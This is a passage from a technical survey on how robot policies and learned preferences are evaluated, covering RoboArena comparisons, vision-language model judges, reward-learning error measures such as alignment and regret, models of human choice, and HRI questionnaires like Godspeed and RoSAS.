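The 11% figure is specific to these policies and tasks. When robots often fail, one will frequently get further than the other, and most people will prefer that one. As policies improve, more comparisons will be between two successful runs with equal progress scores, and evaluators will have to choose on other grounds. The disagreement rate could then rise even if people's tastes stay the same. Some of the 11% may also be error, because the progress scores were rough estimates and nobody asked evaluators to judge the same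 pair again.

The final ranking could hide a real difference in taste among evaluators. If 60% prefer a fast policy and 40% prefer a slower, more careful one, the fast policy gets the higher score, and the ranking doesn't show that the 40% would be better off with the slower one.

### Winning without being good enough

The comparison with the cloth and the screwdriver shows why a win doesn't mean that users would accept the winning run. A person could cover the screwdriver by hand in a couple of seconds, so both runs were probably worse than doing that. RoboArena still records a win, and the ranking model gives it the same weight as a win between two flawless runs.

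The extended model includes task difficulty but doesn't solve this problem. In the table above, the easy and hard rows have the same win and loss rates, even though a user could rely on either policy most of the time in the easy row and on neither in the hard row. Someone who saw only the comparison results could not tell which row they came from.

A ranking can even consist entirely of policies that fail. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on five tasks with a humanoid robot, and none completed any task. The policies could still be ranked because their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, but ranking first would not show that a policy was fit for use in a home.

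Two low progress scores in RoboArena suggest that even the preferred run was poor. But a score of 60 can mean different things to a user. A robot that clears 60% of a table may save someone some work, while one that carries a full glass 60% of the way and then drops it makes more work. Evaluators already write a reason for each choice, so also asking whether they would rather have done the task themselves would add little effort.

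### Who the evaluators were

The evaluators in the 2025 study were mostly the people who ran it. The paper lists 17 contributors who evaluated policies and acknowledges five more people who helped. They worked in laboratories and chose tasks they thought would be informative, which may not be the tasks a household would want done. They also did not depend on the robots to get household work done.

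Hiding the policies' names was sensible, since some evaluators had developed policies that were being tested. But an experienced evaluator might still have recognised a policy from the robot's behaviour. For example, the robot often stood still when running the weakest policy.

Evaluators also had a stake in the results. When Atreya and colleagues opened the system to other researchers, they planned to give evaluators one credit for each comparison they ran, to spend on a comparison involving their own policy. This encourages people to contribute, but it makes many of the judges competitors. Atreya and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 paper that they had not tested how well the system would withstand evaluators who tried to distort the results.

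That became a practical concern in June 2026, when a maintainer reported evidence of manipulation and said the team had taken steps to protect the benchmark (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). According to a blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to assess policies often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Unfinished evaluations could bias a ranking even if every submitted answer was honest, for example if people more often abandoned comparisons that were going badly for a policy they recognised as their own.

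The same post describes two newer policies, DreamZero and Spirit, as near the top of the leaderboard. Spirit was competing for first place after few comparisons, and the maintainers had begun to mark entries with few comparisons. Older policies have continued to perform well. When *MESA* (2026), a simulation benchmark, compared its results with RoboArena's scores in November, π0.5 and π0-FAST were the strongest on both among the policies it covered.

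Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyRank* that RoboArena's use of the Bradley-Terry model carries no statistical guarantee, and they found that such rankings can often be wrong when data are limited. Their alternative concentrates testing on policies that are hard to separate, and leaves a pair unranked until there is enough evidence to keep the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking below a chosen limit. However, they define the correct order by average performance, such as success or progress, so their method can show that one policy gets more done than another, but not that people like how it works.

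To address the shortage of evaluators, Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who compared policies on several kinds of robot in offices, libraries, food courts, factories and homes. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the project collected 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, more than nine times as many as the original RoboArena study. The comparisons covered five specialised robot policies (VLAs) and three general-purpose AI agents. The agents performed about as well as the VLAs, but all eight struggled to complete tasks reliably.

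Paid operators have less reason than competing researchers to favour a particular policy, and a home in Malaysia is a more realistic setting than a laboratory. But the operators judged the runs and then moved on to the next site. The people who lived or worked at each site did not choose between the policies.

### Crowdworkers watching simulated robots

Showing people videos is much cheaper. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to build simulated copies of scenes from recordings of real robots. They ran six VLAs in these copies and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare videos of the results.

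Each worker saw two videos side by side, with the policies' names hidden. They described what each robot had done, then chose the one that performed better or called them equal. The descriptions were meant to make workers pay attention, and Jangir and colleagues found that requiring a written justification made the answers more accurate. Workers also had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight of ten pairs correctly. The researchers had picked pairs with obvious differences in performance, so the quiz tested whether people could recognise a better attempt. They could not have set a similar quiz about taste, because it would have had no correct answers.

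The study collected 8,749 comparisons in 70 simulated scenes. Jangir and colleagues recorded ties but left them out when they fitted the Bradley-Terry model, so the scores can exaggerate how much people cared about the difference. If A beats B 60 times, loses 40 times and ties 900 times, it gets the same score relative to B as if it had won 600 times, lost 400 times and never tied. In the first case, though, most people had no preference. The ties also don't show whether both robots did well or both did badly.

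Besides the human comparisons, the researchers used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, to score the robots' progress. They gave it the video frames and the positions of the objects and the robot, and it estimated what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. They averaged these estimates over the last 30% of the video.

The ranking from these scores exactly matched the human ranking of the six policies. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But two judges can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many individual pairs of runs, as long as their disagreements roughly cancel out. The match therefore supports using the AI scores to rank policies in these scenes, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict which of two runs a given person will prefer.

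The model's instructions also settled some questions on which users might differ. The model was supposed to lower the progress score if the robot severely damaged other objects, but it could ignore a minor disturbance, which might bother a user with a carefully arranged desk. A progress score also doesn't necessarily distinguish skill from luck. Jangir and colleagues describe how one policy, Octo, slowly lowered its arm and earned a high score because the target object happened to be in the way. The RoboArena evaluator who marked down a policy for succeeding by chance would presumably have rated this run lower.

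Jangir and colleagues describe their crowdworkers as "everyday end-users", the people whom robots are meant to serve. The crowdworkers are closer to the general public than roboticists are, but they watched simulated arms handle other people's objects, and they could not hear the motors or feel how close the arm came. They were asked which robot performed better rather than which one they would want at home, and they could not reject both.

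### Vision-language models as judges

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models to compare the two runs. A model first describes each video, covering how smoothly the robot moved, whether one action flowed into the next, how much of the task the robot completed, and how well it controlled its force. The model then compares the two descriptions and must choose A or B, with no ties allowed.

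Wang, Ruan and colleagues tested eight such models on runs from the LIBERO benchmark and from simulated copies of seven real tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and standing up a fallen cup. Three people also judged 200 pairs of videos from each source. On average, the AI judges agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of the LIBERO pairs and 91.9% of the tabletop pairs.

Guessing would give 50% agreement, and some of the pairs were easy to judge because one robot succeeded and the other failed. There were 67 such pairs in each set of 200. If the AI judges agreed with the people on all of them, they agreed on about 74% of the remaining pairs for LIBERO and 88% for the tabletop tasks. If they disagreed on any of the easy pairs, their agreement on the rest was higher.

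The people did not always agree with each other either. All three made the same choice in 78.5% of LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of tabletop pairs, so any two of them agreed about 86% of the time. In the remaining pairs, roughly a fifth of the total, the majority vote counts one person's choice as a mistake, although that person might have had a different preference.

The AI judges' verdicts sometimes depended on the order of the videos. When Wang, Ruan and colleagues swapped the order, the judges chose the same video in 91.5% of cases. The judges tended to favour the first video when the two were close in quality, so the researchers randomised the order to avoid helping any one policy.

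The high agreement also came partly from the instructions, as it did when Liu and colleagues gave their experts a rubric. The people received the same four criteria as the AI judges, in nearly the same words, including the warning "Do NOT hallucinate or infer unstated details". Under these instructions, smooth, steady movement counted in a robot's favour and jerky or hesitant movement counted against it. People do not always value this when they can decide for themselves. Testing whether a vision-language model can predict preferences would require letting people choose first, on any grounds they liked.

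Because the judge must choose one of the two runs, a policy can win nearly every comparison with a weaker policy even if it rarely completes the task. On the tabletop tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 5.3% of simulated runs and SmolVLA in 1.6%. One of the AI judges, Qwen3-VL-4B, gave them Bradley-Terry scores of 9.76 and 0.07. In the form of the model used here, a policy's probability of winning is its own score divided by the sum of the two scores. OpenVLA would therefore win 9.76 / (9.76 + 0.07), or about 99%, of its comparisons with SmolVLA.

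Wang, Ruan and colleagues count being able to tell two failures apart as an advantage. In one pair, the first robot reached into a box and tried to grasp a block, while the second only trembled in place. This comparison helps a developer because it shows that the first robot is closer to working, which a success rate would not reveal. But with either robot, a user who wanted the block would still have to take it out of the box themselves.

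Vision-language models can come very close to RoboArena's scores for whole policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) used them to score runs in a simulator that is itself a neural network. Across eight policies, the correlation with the RoboArena leaderboard was 0.989 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is useful for ranking policies cheaply. It also suggests that RoboArena's scores, although they come from people's preferences, differ mostly because the policies differ in capability, and that evaluators' other likes and dislikes had little effect on the averages.

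### Raters told to set some preferences aside

Li, He and colleagues used human judges for a different purpose in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (October 2026). They built a system in which an AI agent teaches a robot new behaviours, such as a bow, a kick or a handstand. To compare it with other training methods, they asked 57 people to rate videos of the results from 1 to 5. The study covered 19 tasks on four robots, including an AI-designed ostrich and gorilla.

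For each task, participants read the instruction and saw four videos, one from each training method, in random order. They rated each video separately and could give several the same score. A score of 1 meant the robot largely failed the task or moved very badly, and 5 meant it did the task with smooth, coordinated and stable motion.

The participants were given criteria to follow, whereas RoboArena's evaluators could choose their own. A task such as "walk with high steps" allows many different gaits, and participants were told not to favour one valid gait merely because it looked closer to a particular motion. Once a robot met the task's requirements, they were supposed to score it mainly on how well it moved.

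This makes sense for Li, He and colleagues' comparison because their system sometimes changes how a robot performs a task so that the robot can learn it more easily. It would be unfair to mark the result down for looking different from the original plan. Their system received an average rating of 3.97, compared with 3.60 for a version that never revised its planned movements and 2.10 for a method that worked without planned movements.

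A rating of 2 means that the robot met few of the requirements or had substantial problems with its movement, so an average of 2.10 shows that the third method did badly in absolute terms. Pairwise comparisons would have shown only that it ranked last. Like other ordinal ratings, though, these scores don't show whether anyone would keep the robot.

The paper calls this a user preference study, but its instructions exclude much of what a user's preference would normally cover. A rater following similar instructions for the mug task should ignore the direction of the handle, however much they cared about it. In one of the study's own tasks, the system replaced a high-stepping trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together, with a walk that lifts one foot at a time. Both satisfied the instruction, and the walk was easier for the robot to learn. A rater who liked the look of the trot was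 supposed to leave that out of the score.

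## Testing whether a robot has learned a person's preferences

RoboArena combines many evaluators' judgements into one ranking of policies. A robot that serves one person has to learn what that person wants, and researchers need a way to check whether it has. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the common measures and tested how well they indicate a robot's later behaviour. They found that the two most popular kinds were often poor indicators.

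### Rewards and four ways to check them

Researchers usually represent a preference with a few features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as its length or its distance from people. Each feature gets a weight that expresses how much the user cares about it. The reward of a trajectory T is then a weighted sum:

R(T, w) = w₁φ₁(T) + w₂φ₂(T) + … + wₙφₙ(T)

Here φ₁(T) is the value of the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The robot estimates the weights, for example by asking the user to compare trajectories. A planner then looks for the trajectory with the highest reward under the estimate. Let w* be the user's true weights and w′ the estimate, and let T* and T′ be the best trajectories under each. Researchers can check the estimate in four ways:

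- **Weight error** compares w′ with w*. A common version, alignment, is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Another is the mean squared difference between the weights.
- **Regret** is the reward the user loses because the robot used the estimate: R(T*, w*) − R(T′, w*). A related measure, relative reward, divides the reward of T′ by the reward of T*, so that 1 is the best score.
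- **Trajectory similarity** compares T′ with T* directly, for example by averaging the distance between the robot's positions at matching moments.
- **Held-out accuracy** is the share of the user's choices, kept back from training, that the estimate predicts correctly. Log loss uses the same choices but also penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and guessing between two options gives 0.69.

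Wilde and Alonso-Mora cover all of these except trajectory similarity. Trajectory similarity is a weak measure because it treats every centimetre of difference between two paths alike, although five centimetres near a laptop may matter more than fifty over an empty table.

### Three paths past a laptop

Suppose a robot carrying a mug can take one of three paths past a laptop. Each path has a score from 0 to 10 for speed and another for its distance from the laptop (clearance). The user's true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for clearance.

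| Path | Speed | Clearance | True reward (0.6, 0.4) | Estimate A (0.4, 0.6) | Estimate B (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Detour | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Estimate B is closer to the true weights. Each of its weights is off by 0.1, compared with 0.2 for A, and its alignment is 0.98, compared with 0.92. But a robot using B chooses the direct path, which gives the user 0.4 less reward than the best path, while a robot using A chooses the middle path, which is the best one, so its regret is zero. The middle path is best whenever the weight on speed is between 0.375 and about 0.667. The true weight is near the top of that range, so B's small overestimate changes the robot's choice, while A's larger underestimate does not.

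Testing the estimates on held-out choices gives a third result. If the user compares every pair of paths and always picks the better one, each estimate correctly predicts two of the three choices. A wrongly ranks the detour above the direct path, and B wrongly ranks the direct path above the middle one. Only B's mistake changes what the robot does, because the middle path is the best. But B has a much lower log loss under the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.31 against 0.80 for A, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing.

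The result can also reverse in a new situation. If someone moves the laptop and leaves only two paths, with scores of (8, 4) and (4, 9), the user prefers the first by 6.4 to 6.0. B now selects the path the user prefers, while A selects the other.

Zero regret means that the robot chose the best of its own options, but the user may still reject its behaviour and prefer to carry the mug themselves.

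### Which measures carry over to new situations

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. First, the user's regret can be arbitrarily large unless the alignment is exactly 1. Second, a high relative reward in one situation does not guarantee a relative reward above zero in another.

The first result requires features that can take arbitrarily large values. Because T′ is the best trajectory under w′, regret cannot exceed (w* − w′) · (φ(T*) − φ(T′)), the difference in weights multiplied by the difference in features. In the laptop example, this limits B's regret to 0.6. When every feature has a fixed range, a small enough weight error therefore guarantees a small regret, but how small the error must be depends on the features and their scales.

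Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three problems to see what happens in less extreme cases. In the first, a mobile robot that could not turn on the spot traded off path length, jerk and closeness to people. The second was a driving simulator with four features, such as keeping to a lane. In the third, a robot arm served drinks, with eight features covering the choice of drink and how the arm moved over a plate and a stove.

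The experiment used 100 randomly drawn sets of weights instead of running a learning algorithm. Some served as users' true weights, and all 100 served as estimates that a robot might have learned. Repeating this gave 1,000 combinations of user and situation for each problem. The table shows average rank correlations.

| Problem | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in one situation and in another |
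|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Serving drinks | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Alignment doesn't depend on the situation, so the first column also shows how well it predicts reward in a new situation. It was a mediocre predictor in all three problems. In some of the mobile robot cases, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the best possible reward, on a scale normalised for each case.

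Reward in an earlier situation predicted reward in a new one much better when the robot served drinks than in the driving problem. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the correlation in the driving problem as weak, which fits the linear correlation of 0.48 but not the rank correlation of 0.76. The better estimates in one driving situation mostly remained the better ones in another, even though the size of their advantage changed. These correlations are averages, and even in the drinks problem some combinations had a negative correlation, meaning that estimates that did better in one situation tended to do worse in the next.

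Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend the simplest remedy, which is to measure reward in several test situations, perhaps chosen to be difficult. The exact correlations they report may not apply to real learning algorithms, because those algorithms' estimates should be closer to the true weights than random estimates are. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also didn't test how well held-out accuracy predicts later behaviour.

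### What held-out choices can show

The large advantage of held-out accuracy is that it requires only the user's choices, not their true weights. However, its meaning depends on which choices the researchers hold back. *Event2Reward* (2026), which trains reward functions for robots, reports 96.3% accuracy on 433 "preference" pairs from LIBERO tasks. Each pair contained a successful run and a failed one, and the successful run was always the correct answer. The result shows that the model can recognise success, but not that it can predict which of two successful runs someone would prefer.

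A robot can also behave badly even when its learned reward function predicts preferences accurately. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward functions that made very few errors on held-out preferences. Robots that optimised these rewards moved into situations that were unlike those in the training comparisons and had high predicted reward but low true reward. A stronger test would therefore include the trajectories that the robot produces after training.

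A small set of choices may also provide little information about a reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, a reward's agreement with earlier preferences predicted later ones comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. An AI model supplied those preferences, and a person might tire before making that many comparisons.

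### When the true reward is missing

Calculating weight error or regret requires the user's true weights, which no real user can supply. A person may know that they want the mug kept away from the laptop without knowing whether clearance should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. Simulated users avoid this problem because researchers set the users' weights themselves.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing which robot behaviours a user should rank, and shows how the results change when real people take part. With simulated users, Infogain, which selects the most informative questions, did best on both alignment and regret in four simulated tasks, including driving and designing a robot's face.

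The researchers then had 14 people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make gestures. Since they could not observe these people's true preferences, they used questionnaires and asked participants to rank the three methods. Infogain came last, averaging 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers' own method, which showed people steadily better behaviours as they taught the robot, came first with 1.48. These rankings reflect the experience of teaching, so they don't contradict the simulation or show which method learned people's preferences most accurately.

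A language model can also stand in for the user. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used a fixed preference profile to answer questions and was instructed never to invent other preferences. Evaluators can therefore check every answer, but only against the profile.

### Giving participants a preference to teach

Researchers can keep real people in the experiment by telling them what to prefer. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) did this to test FLEX, a system that learns from typed corrections which features matter. If a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove irrelevant features such as distance from a bowl. It then learns each feature's weight from demonstrations.

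The study had 12 participants. Each saw the robot's current trajectory beside a goal trajectory that was optimal under a preference the researchers had set, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. For each of three systems, participants typed five corrections to bring the robot's trajectory closer to the goal. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could score the resulting trajectories from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

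FLEX learned the assigned reward by the end of the five corrections, although experts rather than participants supplied the demonstrations in this test. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than a system that could only add features on performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Compared with a system that could only remove features, FLEX was rated significantly higher only on understanding their intent.

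Assigning the preference also made avoiding all electronics correct by definition, so broadening the correction improved the score. With a real user, FLEX would have to determine how broadly the correction applies, since someone who mentions their laptop may not care about coffee near an old calculator. A robot most needs to learn from its user when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. The paper acknowledges that FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for these.

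A larger study appeared in August 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement and taught the robot by building pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see.

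This meant participants might repeat what the robot had already learned. In one condition, they got no information about its progress. In another, the robot showed a summary of what it had learned. In a third, it chose a statement to correct the participant's likely misunderstanding of what it had learned.

The corrective statements led to better final alignment than the summaries, by 0.24 standard deviations of the differences between conditions, and better than no information, by 0.30. They also did better than no information on regret, by 0.24, but their advantage over summaries was only 0.07 and not statistically significant. The results may differ because final alignment included the effect of the second teacher's lessons, while regret counted only improvements during the participant's own turns, so this may not be another case in which weight error and regret disagree.

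*CRED* (2026) used a similar design with 25 participants, whose task instructions defined the true reward. All three studies test whether people can communicate a known goal and whether the robot can learn it. This is part of learning a person's preferences, because a robot that can't learn a preference from someone looking at a picture of it will probably struggle with a vaguer one.

But participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, decide between conflicting wishes, or notice that the available features missed something they cared about. They also had no reason to reject a result that matched the picture, even if they disliked the arrangement or set their own table differently.

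### Predicting ten people's own choices

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) collected people's own choices instead. Ten participants each considered the same 1,800 scenarios, such as a wheelchair user in a crowded tourist attraction. Each scenario had a picture and five written descriptions of what a robot might do. Participants could select several actions if they liked them equally, and picked an average of 2.24 per scenario.

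The researchers also gave participants a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality and trust in robots. They had recruited 20 people and kept the 10 whose answers differed most. They then tested how well 18 AI models could predict each person's choices, with and without information from the questionnaire.

The main score is the average of an overlap score, which measures how much the predicted and actual selections overlap, and a match score, which is 100% if at least one action matches. For example, if a person picks actions 1 and 2 and a model predicts 1 and 3, the overlap score is 50% and the match score is 100%, so the main score is 75%.

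The models scored between 48% and 66% without a profile and between 53% and 75% with what Zhang and colleagues call the "best profile". Every model improved, but two features of the evaluation make these gains hard to interpret.

The researchers tried the full profile and nine individual traits for each person and model, then reported whichever scored highest. Some of the improvement comes from choosing the best score after seeing the results. For one participant, the model InternVL3.5-4B scored 61.3% with no profile, 61.7% with the full profile and 66.1% with the best single trait. The wrong part of a profile could also lower a model's score. For a second participant, another model's score fell from 57% to between 42% and 47% when it received any single trait, but rose to 70% with the full profile.

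Second, the scoring favours answers that select more actions. A model that always selected all five would always get a match. Since people picked 2.24 actions on average, its overlap score would be between about 54% and 62%, and its overall score between about 77% and 81%. That would beat every result with a profile, without using any information about the person. In the wheelchair example, a model predicted one action without the profile and three with it, so longer answers may account for part of the profile's apparent benefit.

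A method that summarised lessons from a model's past mistakes gives somewhat better evidence of learning. Zhang and colleagues developed the lessons on 100 scenarios and tested them on 850 others. Five models improved on their best-profile scores by 1.4 to 8.9 percentage points, although the scoring problem applies here too.

RobotEQ 3.0 comes closer to measuring people's own preferences than the studies that assigned preferences, but it concerns what a robot should do rather than how it should move. It also doesn't separate preference from acceptance, because participants had to select the actions they considered "most appropriate", and someone can consider an action appropriate without wanting it. The researchers had already removed unreasonable actions, and participants had to select at least one of the rest, so they could not say that they would rather the robot did nothing.

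### What people judge when they compare two clips

Learning from comparisons also requires an assumption about how people make them. Robots often learn from comparisons of segments, which are short clips of a trajectory, and most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people may instead judge how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions. Their term for this departure is also regret, but it describes a segment rather than an error in a learned reward.

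Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and every step costs 1. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 choice, although most people would surely prefer the first. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the most reward the robot can still collect from a given position. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Using this difference in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first.

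The two models can even favour opposite segments. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one segment ends with a car speeding towards a wall, while the other shows a car scraping the wall as it escapes a serious crash. The first has the higher summed reward because it ends before the car crashes.

Assuming the wrong model of how people judge can distort what the robot learns. If people judge by regret, their choices in the grid example reflect a penalty of 0 for each step towards the goal and 2 for each step away. An algorithm that assumes they judge by summed reward will learn this difference of 2, but adding a constant to every step doesn't change its predictions when the segments are equally long. It could therefore learn a reward of 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. A robot with that reward gains 1 each time it steps back and forward again, so it earns more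 by pacing forever than by reaching the goal. The comparisons can't show whether the robot should finish, just as those in the mug example couldn't show whether the user would accept the robot at all, because in both cases a constant cancels out.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a van makes deliveries. Within the game, players gained $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

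The regret model had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret fitted better but left much unexplained. When the algorithm had only about 18 to 90 choices to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With more data, both models did well. Like the teaching studies, this experiment assigned the reward, so it shows how people apply a goal they have learned rather than what they want.

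The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, but they may not when the robot is unfamiliar. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a movement by the reward so far plus the reward they expect to follow. A person who wrongly believes that the arm is about to hit a glass might reject a movement they would otherwise like, and an algorithm could wrongly infer that they dislike the movement itself. *SP3O* (2026) offers a compromise between summed reward and regret, and notes that most work still uses summed reward.

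Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by showing people complete trajectories, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. When two trajectories start in the same place, run to the end and have predictable results, regret and summed reward predict the same preference. However, a choice between two long trajectories reveals less about which part of the movement the person liked.

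The way researchers ask people to choose also affects their choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught every participant the same reward but varied what they saw or learned before choosing. Displaying each segment's summed reward or its regret made people's choices follow the displayed measure more closely. Training people to use either measure had a similar effect in the same game. In some settings, changing only the wording of the question shifted their choices. A test on held-out choices would miss this influence if those choices were collected with the same screen and question as the training data.

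## Questionnaire answers and the robot people choose

Researchers often ask people to fill in a questionnaire after meeting a robot. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) found such questionnaires in more than half of the papers from a leading conference on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019. Most questionnaires cover one robot at a time. Researchers can compare two robots' scores, but treating the result as a preference assumes that people would choose the robot they rated higher.

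### What the scales ask

Two questionnaires are especially common. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced the Godspeed series, in which people mark a position from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), introduced in 2017, people rate how closely each of 18 words applies, usually from 1 to 7. The table uses the items listed in *Godspeed scale* (2024) and *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), two entries in a database of scales for human-robot interaction research.

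| Scale | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed | Anthropomorphism | fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, moving rigidly/moving elegantly |
| Godspeed | Animacy | dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive, apathetic/responsive |
| Godspeed | Likeability | dislike/like, unfriendly/friendly, unkind/kind, unpleasant/pleasant, awful/nice |
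| Godspeed | Perceived intelligence | incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable, irresponsible/responsible, unintelligent/intelligent, foolish/sensible |
| Godspeed | Perceived safety | anxious/relaxed, agitated/calm, quiescent/surprised |
| RoSAS | Warmth | happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate, emotional |
| RoSAS | Competence | capable, responsive, interactive, reliable, competent, knowledgeable |
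| RoSAS | Discomfort | scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful, aggressive |

The original RoSAS prompt asks about "the category robots", so researchers have to adapt it to ask about a particular robot. In *The Sounds of Softness. Designing Sound for Human-Soft Robot Interaction*, for example, participants rated "the robot you have just experienced".

The score for a dimension is usually the average of its items. If someone rates the six warmth words 2, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 4, the robot's warmth score is 3.5. Averaging reduces random error. If each answer contains an independent error of the same typical size, the average of six answers has about 41% as much error as a single answer. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that pushes all six answers the same way, such as one caused by a wish to be polite.

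Researchers check whether the items belong together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation r between them,

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The customary minimum for alpha is 0.7. Adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation between them stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and six give 0.72. Schrum and colleagues also point out that a high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure only one thing.

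The perceived safety items concern the person's own state, and one of them is scored in the opposite direction to the others. In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people who were more surprised by a robot arm also tended to be more anxious. Someone who feels relaxed (5), calm (5) and not at all surprised (1) would average 3.67 unless the researcher reversed the last item, which would raise the average to 5.

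The HRI Scale Database rates RoSAS at 85% and Godspeed at 23%. The ratings reflect how many of 13 criteria for developing a scale each scale's original paper met, such as testing whether the items group together as intended. They don't measure how well people's answers predict which robot they choose. The database also gives 23% to the System Usability Scale, which Schrum and colleagues recommend as a validated scale.

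None of the items in the table measures whether the robot did a job the way the person wanted. Bartneck and colleagues advise using Godspeed scores to compare robots rather than as absolute values. A likeability score of 4 therefore doesn't show that someone would keep the robot.

### Three behaviours of the same robot

Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, tested whether either questionnaire predicts which robot a person would choose to meet again. Their 36 participants interacted with a small ball-shaped robot on a round table. They could push it with a wand, and their only task was to find out whether it behaved differently in three sessions:

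- **Condition A:** the robot adapted its behaviour during the session but could not sense how close the wand was.
- **Condition B:** the robot could sense the wand, but it replayed adaptations recorded in an earlier session.
- **Condition C:** the robot could sense the wand and adapted during the session.

The adaptation program encouraged varied but predictable movement, such as spinning or accelerating. Scheunemann and colleagues deliberately made the three behaviours similar. If one robot had stood still, nearly everyone might have rated it poorly and rejected it, and almost any questionnaire would then have seemed to predict people's choices well.

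Participants completed both questionnaires after each session. On average, they rated condition A significantly higher for likeability and lower for discomfort than B and C. Most other differences were small. At the end, they said which robot they would pick for another interaction. Eleven chose A, seven chose B, thirteen chose C, and five had no preference. The robot with the highest average likeability was therefore not the most popular choice, although the numbers are too close to show that people generally preferred C.

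Scheunemann and colleagues compared each person's choice with the condition that person had scored highest on each dimension, because averages cannot show whether the people who liked A most were the ones who chose it. If someone's warmth scores were 3 for A, 4.3 for B and 2 for C, warmth predicted that they would choose B. This method allows for people who use the scale differently. Someone disappointed that the robot wasn't like a film character might give low scores throughout but still rate one session above the others.

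The researchers used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely an association at least this strong would be if ratings and choices were unrelated. They measured its strength with the uncertainty coefficient:

U = [H(choice) − H(choice, given the top-rated condition)] / H(choice)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of 0 means the ratings give no information about the choice, and 1 means they determine it. The analysis left out people who had no preference or whose highest score was tied.

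| Dimension | People included | p-value | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 29 | 0.033 | 0.178 |
| Competence | 28 | 0.007 | 0.135 |
| Low discomfort | 25 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Likeability | 26 | 0.118 | 0.063 |
| Animacy | 26 | 0.593 | 0.054 |
| Perceived intelligence | 27 | 0.487 | 0.049 |
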